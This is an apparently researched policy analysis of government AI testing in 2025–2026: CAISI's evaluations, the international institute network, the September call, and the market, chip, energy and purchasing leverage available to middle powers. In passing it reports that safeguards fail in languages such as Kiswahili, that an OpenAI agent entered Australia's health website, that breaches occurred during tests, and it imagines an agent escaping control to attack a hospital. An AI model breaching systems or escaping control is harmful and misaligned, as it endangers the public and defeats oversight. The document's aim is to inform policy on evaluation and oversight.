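Donald Trump said in September that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed, but his government was already testing frontier models. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators could see what a model could do if someone got past its protections.

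Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements that month, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the ones they had made under Joe Biden. All five major American developers were then taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but their participation was voluntary.

In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out Trump's new order on model testing. Its internal work continued, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre may not have stopped publishing entirely, since its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. But other governments could no longer count on seeing what the centre learned about American models.

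In late June the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of its GPT-5.6 model. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview period. Hashim called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime, though one without defined standards for what made a model safe to release. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

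None of the governments behind the September call is known to have held back an American frontier model in this way. Trump's words were therefore a poor guide to how far his government would go. The centre's work would have been too, because Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the centre had little influence on these decisions. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline, but rival advisers and cabinet members shaped the outcome.

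By November the centre had no permanent head. The White House had forced out one director after four days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Officials had also asked the centre to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked, while others hoped that the centre would gain influence and money. Both outcomes are possible, because an agency that works closely with the president can get its advice used more easily but has more trouble protecting its independence.

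### The institutes after their founders left office

Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. Britain changed the name in February, days after Keir Starmer refused to sign the Paris summit statement. The renamed AI Security Institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. The United States followed in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

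After Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", the American centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The names changed more than the testing did. Tom's Hardware found that the American centre still mainly evaluated models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre also leads a taskforce on national security testing that had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In October, under its newest name, the centre released a set of 600 chemistry questions with Scale AI, covering topics with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the roughly 30 models tested often answered even after recognising that a question could be dangerous.

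The two institutes differ more because of their funding than because of their names. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the American figure at about $15 million by including part of a loan, and counted more than three times as many staff at the British institute. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses in their new models but listed none found by the American one.

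The British institute also seems to have changed the prime minister's mind. AI was largely a peripheral issue for Burnham when he took office. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* relayed one commentator's view that it took a letter from the institute and the attack on the welfare department to alarm him. The two came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered more. An agency that a government funds for years can give a later leader reasons to act that its founder did not have.

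#### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Their joint tests have mostly taught them how to test:

- In the first, in 2024, experts led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They found that small differences in method could change the results, so two institutes might disagree about the same model without either making a mistake.
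- In the second, in 2025, members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Safeguards varied between languages, and using another AI model to mark the answers was not always reliable without a human check.
- The third, also in 2025, covered AI agents, with a focus on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The participants were mainly interested in problems of method and did not try to rank the models.

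The second exercise supports the September call's request for trusted evaluation in every region, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Kiswahili. This makes Kenya's participation useful to the other members, even though Kenya has no large institute.

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it focuses on testing methods, and Britain coordinates it. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 and issued guidance on good practice.

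The United States was still a member then, but its part in the joint work had shrunk. It helped lead the first exercise, under Biden. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the network's account of the third exercise, lists the other nine founding members as participants but not the United States. The American centre is also instructed to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under those instructions, it can help improve a test but would struggle to support a foreign government that wanted to make the test compulsory.

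Cooperation between agencies therefore continued after political support weakened, but mainly on technical questions that no leader had to defend. Decisions made above the agencies can also disrupt it. ITPro reported in October that the British institute had "once again" received access to major American models before release, which suggests that its access had been interrupted earlier.

### Did signing change what governments did?

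If signatories of the September call do more to oversee AI than other countries over the next few years, signing may have changed their behaviour, perhaps by helping a minister win an argument over money. Or they may already have been planning to act. This is the selection problem, which arises because governments choose whether to sign, so signatories differ from other countries before they act on their promise.

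An invented example with 100 countries shows how misleading a simple comparison can be:

| Countries that passed a testing law | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Already willing to regulate | 12 of 15 (80%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Not yet willing | 1 of 5 (20%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| All countries | 13 of 20 (65%) | 14 of 80 (17.5%) |

Signatories are almost four times as likely as other countries to pass a law, a gap of 47.5 percentage points. Among equally willing countries, the gap is only ten points. The rest arises because most signatories were already willing, while most other countries were not. In real life the comparison is even harder, because nobody can directly observe how willing a government was.

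Political scientists have debated this question by studying a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as imports, without the fund's approval. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted the rule were less likely to restrict these payments, and concluded that the legal commitment influenced them.

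Jana von Stein challenged this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She built a statistical model of whether governments accept the rule and whether they obey it, and allowed hidden factors, such as a government's willingness to comply, to affect both. Once she accounted for these factors, the commitment itself had little effect. In her view, the treaty mainly screened governments by attracting those that would have complied anyway.

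Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accepted that selection was a real problem but argued that a treaty can both attract willing governments and constrain them afterwards. They also thought von Stein's result depended too heavily on her model's assumptions. When they compared governments that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. However, researchers can match governments this way only on characteristics they can measure. The exchange did not settle how much the treaty mattered, but both sides agreed that good behaviour by signatories does not prove that signing caused it.

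The September call shows clear signs of selection. Four of the nine countries that founded the institutes' network (44 per cent) signed the call at its launch, compared with 16 of the other 184 UN members (about 9 per cent). Those four, Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, had committed to work on testing nearly two years earlier. The organisers may also have been more likely to telephone governments they knew were interested, which would strengthen the pattern.

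The call is also likely to have a weaker effect than the IMF's rule. Article VIII is legally binding and forbids a specific practice, and the fund monitors its members. The September call has none of these features.

Australia is the likeliest case of a signature influencing policy. It had no plan for a frontier AI regulator in July, signed in September and announced one in November. But in September the government also learned that an OpenAI agent had entered its health website, and it presented the regulator as a response to that breach. Signing may have made the decision easier, because Anthony Albanese had already publicly endorsed mandatory testing and independent evaluation, but there is no evidence that it was the main reason.

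Norway, which was not a founding member of the network, joined the call and then arranged in November to work with the British institute on evaluation. This was a new step, but Jonas Gahr Støre had started the call himself, so his government was willing to act before anyone signed.

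## Can a coalition without the United States and China affect frontier AI?

A coalition without the United States and China can influence how companies test and sell frontier models in its members' markets, but it has little control over how they develop those models elsewhere. Its best leverage is access to the European market. Its greatest weakness is that the US government can tell American companies not to cooperate, as it did for a few weeks in autumn 2026.

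### The objection

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so their laboratories and unreleased models are under the authority of two governments that did not sign the September call. Suppose a company in California is training a model that can break into computer networks. Norway cannot send an inspector or order the company to stop, and it may not know about the training. Norwegian regulators can act only once the company offers the model to customers in Norway.

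That may be too late, because the July breaches happened during tests, before any sale. Amodei's fear that AI will help build its successors faster also concerns models that a company uses internally and may never sell.

Even the United States could not slow frontier AI for long by itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Countries with hardly any frontier developers have much less AI development to pause.

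Strict rules could also leave the signatories worse off. Developers might release models in their countries later or not at all, and investors might build data centres elsewhere. Losing access to a model can also weaken a country's security, because attackers who have the model could exploit weaknesses that the government didn't find without it. In Britain, two government pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

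The objection is largely right about training. But frontier developers also need customers, chips, electricity and investment, and the signatories supply some of each.

### Market access

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model and can also require it to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. OpenAI and Anthropic have Irish subsidiaries that serve European customers, so European authorities can act against a company in their own jurisdiction.

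A single country can sometimes change an AI company's behavior just by restricting access to its market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. These changes were easy to make, so Italy's success does not show that OpenAI would delay a new model worldwide to keep Italian customers.

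The main weakness is the risk of American retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A large coalition could resist such threats better than a single country if its members did not make separate deals with Washington. Recalling a model also does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

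### Chip-making equipment

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It sold 44 of them in 2024, at an average price of about €190 million. Chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan need them to make the processors that train frontier models. The Dutch government controls their export and has never allowed one to go to China.

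The Netherlands could refuse further exports of ASML's machines until the United States accepted some form of oversight, but this would be slow because existing machines would keep working for as long as their owners had parts and servicing. It would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which do not decide how OpenAI trains its models. The United States could also retaliate directly, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the machines' light source.

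The Netherlands could make better use of its position by helping to track chips. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose depends on knowing where new AI chips go, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Dutch export licences could require ASML's customers to report their production of AI chips. Germany would be a useful partner because the German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines.

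### Data-centre sites, energy and capital

Norway and the United Arab Emirates could each refuse a data centre a permit or grid connection unless its operator agreed to admit inspectors or report very large training runs. Norway has plentiful hydroelectric power, and in July 2025 OpenAI announced plans to use a 230-megawatt data centre near Narvik. The United Arab Emirates has land, energy and money for much larger sites. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

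Either country could impose this condition alone, but a company that disliked the terms could build elsewhere, so the condition would work better if several governments adopted it. The Emirates also need American permission to import the most advanced chips. If Trump carries out his November threat to stop American companies from building data centres abroad, neither country will have many new projects to put conditions on.

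Norway's energy may be more useful for running the coalition's own computers. According to the Cabinet Office's account of November's British-Norwegian agreement, ministers planned to explore secure commercial hosting for national computing resources and public services. Evaluators could use similar facilities to test models without relying on a developer's computers.

The United Arab Emirates and Norway own shares in AI companies. The Emirati investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has about $2 trillion and owns roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including stakes in Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. An investor can demand safety terms when a company needs money, but a small shareholder has little influence afterwards. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes.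 Norway also runs its fund as a financial investor rather than a tool of foreign policy, so using it to force AI testing would be a serious break with its practice.

### Public purchasing

Any government could refuse to buy a frontier model unless an independent evaluator had tested it. Governments in rich countries spend around 13 per cent of national output on goods, services and construction, although AI is only a small part of that. A ministry can usually add such a condition to its contracts without a new law, so public purchasing is the easiest form of leverage for one country to use alone.

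The United States already uses its purchases to influence AI models. A July 2025 order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of the federal government, according to *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World*, a policy brief from the Dutch research institute Clingendael (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026). In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but the company continued to release new ones despite losing a very large customer.

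A coalition without the United States and China could still improve testing through its purchasing rules. If Canada, Germany and Singapore used the same contract terms, an evaluation done for one could count for all three, and banks and hospitals could copy the terms.

### Testing expertise

A skilled institute can find weaknesses that a developer missed, which gives the developer a reason to cooperate. But the UK AI Security Institute's experience in autumn 2026 shows how easily that cooperation can end. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK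 access to new AI models for safety tests*.

The Trump administration had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, also credited a recent summit with King Charles. When Bloomberg asked whether the agreement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was, NDTV Profit reported.

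Britain is a close American ally with the world's best-funded institute for testing frontier models, yet a request from Washington still interrupted the institute's work. Singapore's and Canada's institutes have less money and probably less influence in Washington, so they should expect at least as much difficulty. They can still test models that anyone can download, and commercial models after release, but neither kind of testing would prevent an accident.

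The following table compares who can use each source of leverage and how soon it could affect a developer.

| Source of leverage | Main holders | Can one country use it alone? | When a developer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | EU, Canada, Australia | Yes, for cheap demands; expensive ones need a large market | At the next release in that market |
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Germany | Legally yes, but it would need allies to withstand retaliation | After months or years |
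| Sites and energy | Norway, United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless the company can easily build elsewhere | When planning a new data centre |
| Capital | United Arab Emirates, Norway | Yes, mainly when the company needs money | At the next investment round |
| Public purchasing | Every signatory | Yes | At the next government contract |
| Testing expertise | EU, Singapore, Canada, Australia | Yes, if the developer gives access | Before the next release |

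### An example: no sale without independent evaluation

If the signatories made independent evaluation a condition of sale, their share of the world economy would give a rough idea of how much business a developer would risk by refusing evaluation.

In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected world output of $123.6 trillion for 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The 20 countries that backed the September call at its launch account for about $19 trillion of that, or 15 to 16 per cent. Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia produce about three-fifths of the group's output. Adding the four newcomers The Straits Times named in October (Cyprus, France, Sierra Leone and Switzerland) raises the share of world output to about 19 per cent. If the whole EU joined the original 20 countries in imposing the condition, the group would produce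 about a quarter of world output, close to the American share.

Output is an imperfect guide to AI sales, because some countries use much more AI than others. Von der Leyen said that 66 per cent of Finnish businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 37 per cent across the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

#### The developer's choice

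A hypothetical developer has $20 billion a year left from its worldwide sales after paying to run its models. The signatories account for 15 per cent of this, or $3 billion. An independent evaluation programme costs the developer $100 million a year. If the tests delay new models worldwide, each month of delay costs it another $1 billion because customers move to competitors.

The developer has three choices. It can hold back each new model everywhere until the evaluation is finished. It can release the new model elsewhere at once and keep customers in the signatory countries on an older one until the new one passes. Running two versions adds $200 million a year in costs, but the delay affects only 15 per cent of its business. Or it can withdraw from the signatory countries and lose $3 billion.

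| Total delay to new models in a year | Comply everywhere | Separate regional version | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $300 million | $3 billion |
| One month | $1.1 billion | $450 million | $3 billion |
| Three months | $3.1 billion | $750 million | $3 billion |

If testing causes no delay, the developer complies everywhere. Once the delay exceeds about a week, a regional version is cheaper. The developer does not withdraw in any of these cases, so the signatories would get tested models. But companies elsewhere would already be using the untested ones, and an AI agent that escaped control in Texas could still attack a hospital in Oslo.

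Some companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU while still selling their other services there. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023, but EU users had to wait until July. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing Llama models from the EU. Both companies cited or faced uncertainty over European privacy rules.

A larger coalition would not solve this problem. If the signatories provided 25 per cent of the developer's business, withdrawing from their markets would cost the developer $5 billion, but a regional version after a one-month delay would still cost only half as much as complying everywhere.

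#### A condition on the company

The signatories could close this gap by applying the condition to the company instead of the version it sells them. A developer could sell in their markets only if independent evaluators tested all its frontier models before release anywhere. It could no longer comply by offering a regional version, so it would have to comply everywhere or withdraw. With the invented numbers, it would comply as long as the delay was less than about three months. If the signatories provided 25 per cent of its business, it would accept a delay of almost five months.

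A small country could not impose the condition alone, so a larger market makes a difference here. Finland, for example, produces 0.27 per cent of world output, according to Statistics Times' *projected world gdp ranking*. If it provided the same share of the developer's business, leaving Finland would cost the developer about $54 million a year, less than the evaluation programme would.

The stricter condition would also be much harder to defend politically. The coalition would be using its markets to control what an American company may sell to Americans, and Trump would very likely object. He could order the company to deny evaluators access, as the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to do with the British institute. The company would then be unable to meet the condition, and the signatories would have to drop the condition or lose access to the model. The calculation also covers only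 models for sale, so a company could still use an untested model in its own research.

Even so, companies might need less pressure than these numbers suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised in the Paris Call to support independent evaluation, and both want international standards. If the coalition agreed on one evaluation that every member recognised, a developer would have more reason to comply than if each country required its own.

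### Strategies for middle powers

A middle power is a state other than the United States or China that has economic and diplomatic weight. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and governments proposed four main strategies for such countries. Middle powers can press for a deal between Washington and Beijing, set common standards, build their own models together, or align with one of the two great powers.

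#### Pressing for a US-China deal

The strongest argument for this strategy is that only the United States and China can stop most frontier training. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned about the risk of human extinction from AI, describe a possible deal between the two countries. They would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Inspectors would check how data centres used their chips.

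Other countries would matter more than this leadership suggests. Scher and colleagues estimated that if nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, the next-closest developer could reach the frontier in a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore need other governments to join, and those governments could ask for something in return. The governing council would at first have only the United States and China as members, but the proposal leaves room for states with "specific leverage over AI development", which would give the Netherlands a good claim to a seat.

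The main criticism is that middle powers cannot bring about the agreement and might dislike its terms. The training limit is lower than the amount of computation used to train some existing models, including China's DeepSeek-R1, so France's Mistral AI could not train models on that scale. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI abilities and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Trump and Xi's "joint guardrails" fall far short of such an agreement.

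#### Setting common standards

Støre and Stubb chose this strategy with the September call, and Burnham wants a single set of global standards through the G20. Støre also favoured the G7 and G20 because he found them more focused than the UN, according to DCNews. In the best case, common tests would save companies money and give smaller countries a say in how evaluators judge the models their citizens use.

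Heijmans and colleagues recommend that the Netherlands offer partner countries its experience in governing AI. Their examples include a public register of government algorithms and a method for assessing algorithms' effects on human rights. Such tools could help South Africa or Indonesia decide whether to use AI in public services. They are much less useful for testing whether a frontier model can carry out a cyberattack, which requires different expertise and access to the model.

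Access is also the main problem with the whole strategy. A company can help write a standard and then refuse to let anyone check whether it complies. Common standards therefore work best when members also adopt the same condition for purchasing or market access.

#### Pooling resources to build models

If the signatories had their own frontier developers, they could inspect those developers' training and would have an alternative if the United States cut off access. The EU is planning seven very large computing centres, or "AI gigafactories", and mobilising about €30 billion for them, The Brussels Times reported. That sum is about 6 per cent of the €500 billion that von der Leyen said "tech sovereignty" would require.

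Heijmans and colleagues advise European countries to divide up the work. For example, Germany could concentrate on AI for manufacturing and Estonia on digital public services. They also favour adaptable open models, which would help partner countries avoid dependence on a single supplier. The Netherlands launched its own language model, GPT-NL, in February 2026 and is testing it in government agencies.

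A national language model can handle routine office work, but it gives a government no power over the companies at the frontier. Catching up with them is expensive and may fail. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026), a separate report for the Dutch foreign ministry, warned that countries already behind might do better to fund research and specialised uses. If a country did catch up, its new frontier developer would add to the competition that makes companies hurry. Governments that had paid for the developer would also have a financial reason to oversee it less strictly.

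#### Joining one side

A country can instead accept its dependence and try to become a valued partner. Heijmans and colleagues describe Britain as regulating lightly, keeping close ties with American companies and focusing on foreign investment. They think this helps development but creates risks for Britain's control over its data. Several draft AI laws, including one to create a central AI authority, were on hold when they wrote in April.

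Britain's experience offers evidence for both supporters and critics. Its institute's early access to American models gave the government information that few others had, but the institute lost that access for weeks despite this close relationship. Britain probably recovered it faster than a country on worse terms with Washington would have. But a partner whose access depends on lobbying and royal diplomacy will hesitate to regulate the companies that provide it.

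Aligning with China similarly appeals to countries that want open models and worry about American restrictions. Members of China's AI cooperation organisation might gain technology and training, but so far China has not offered foreign evaluators access to its leading models either.

Most middle powers will combine these strategies. Canada works on common standards while paying for its own computing capacity, and Australia has called for a US-China deal while planning a national regulator. For countries that mainly want oversight, common standards and a well-funded institute look like the best use of limited money. They cost far less than a frontier model and would still be useful if the United States and China reached an agreement.

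### Preparation or the appearance of progress?

Supporters of the September coalition can argue that it is preparing texts and institutions for the great powers to join later. Scher and colleagues make a similar case for drafting agreements in advance, so that leaders have measures ready when they decide to act. A serious accident could prompt that decision and leave governments little time to develop a testing standard from scratch. The coalitions that wrote the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions also showed that governments can write a treaty without waiting for the United States and China.

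A coalition without the United States and China is worth trying because American policy is changeable. The administration reversed its position on British testing within weeks, and Trump's language on guardrails softened between September and November. Several leading American developers also want global rules, according to reporter.gr's account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

The opposing view is that leaders get credit for acting while companies carry on as before, as Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch warned could happen. Governments may also use international talks as a reason to delay laws at home.

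The signatories have shown little sign of that so far. Australia announced a regulator seven weeks after signing, and the Commission continued to question companies under the AI Act. The criticism applies better to Britain, which did not sign at the launch and has ambitious plans for global standards but no frontier AI bill.

The case for preparatory work is strongest when the work would be useful even if the United States and China never joined. Common incident categories would help Singapore and Norway compare failures next year, and governments could use an agreed definition of "sufficient access" directly in their contracts. Drafting a constitution for a global inspectorate is harder to justify now because its value depends almost entirely on whether the United States and China join. By early December 2026, the coalition had not published a standard, a test or a draft agreement for anyone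 to join.
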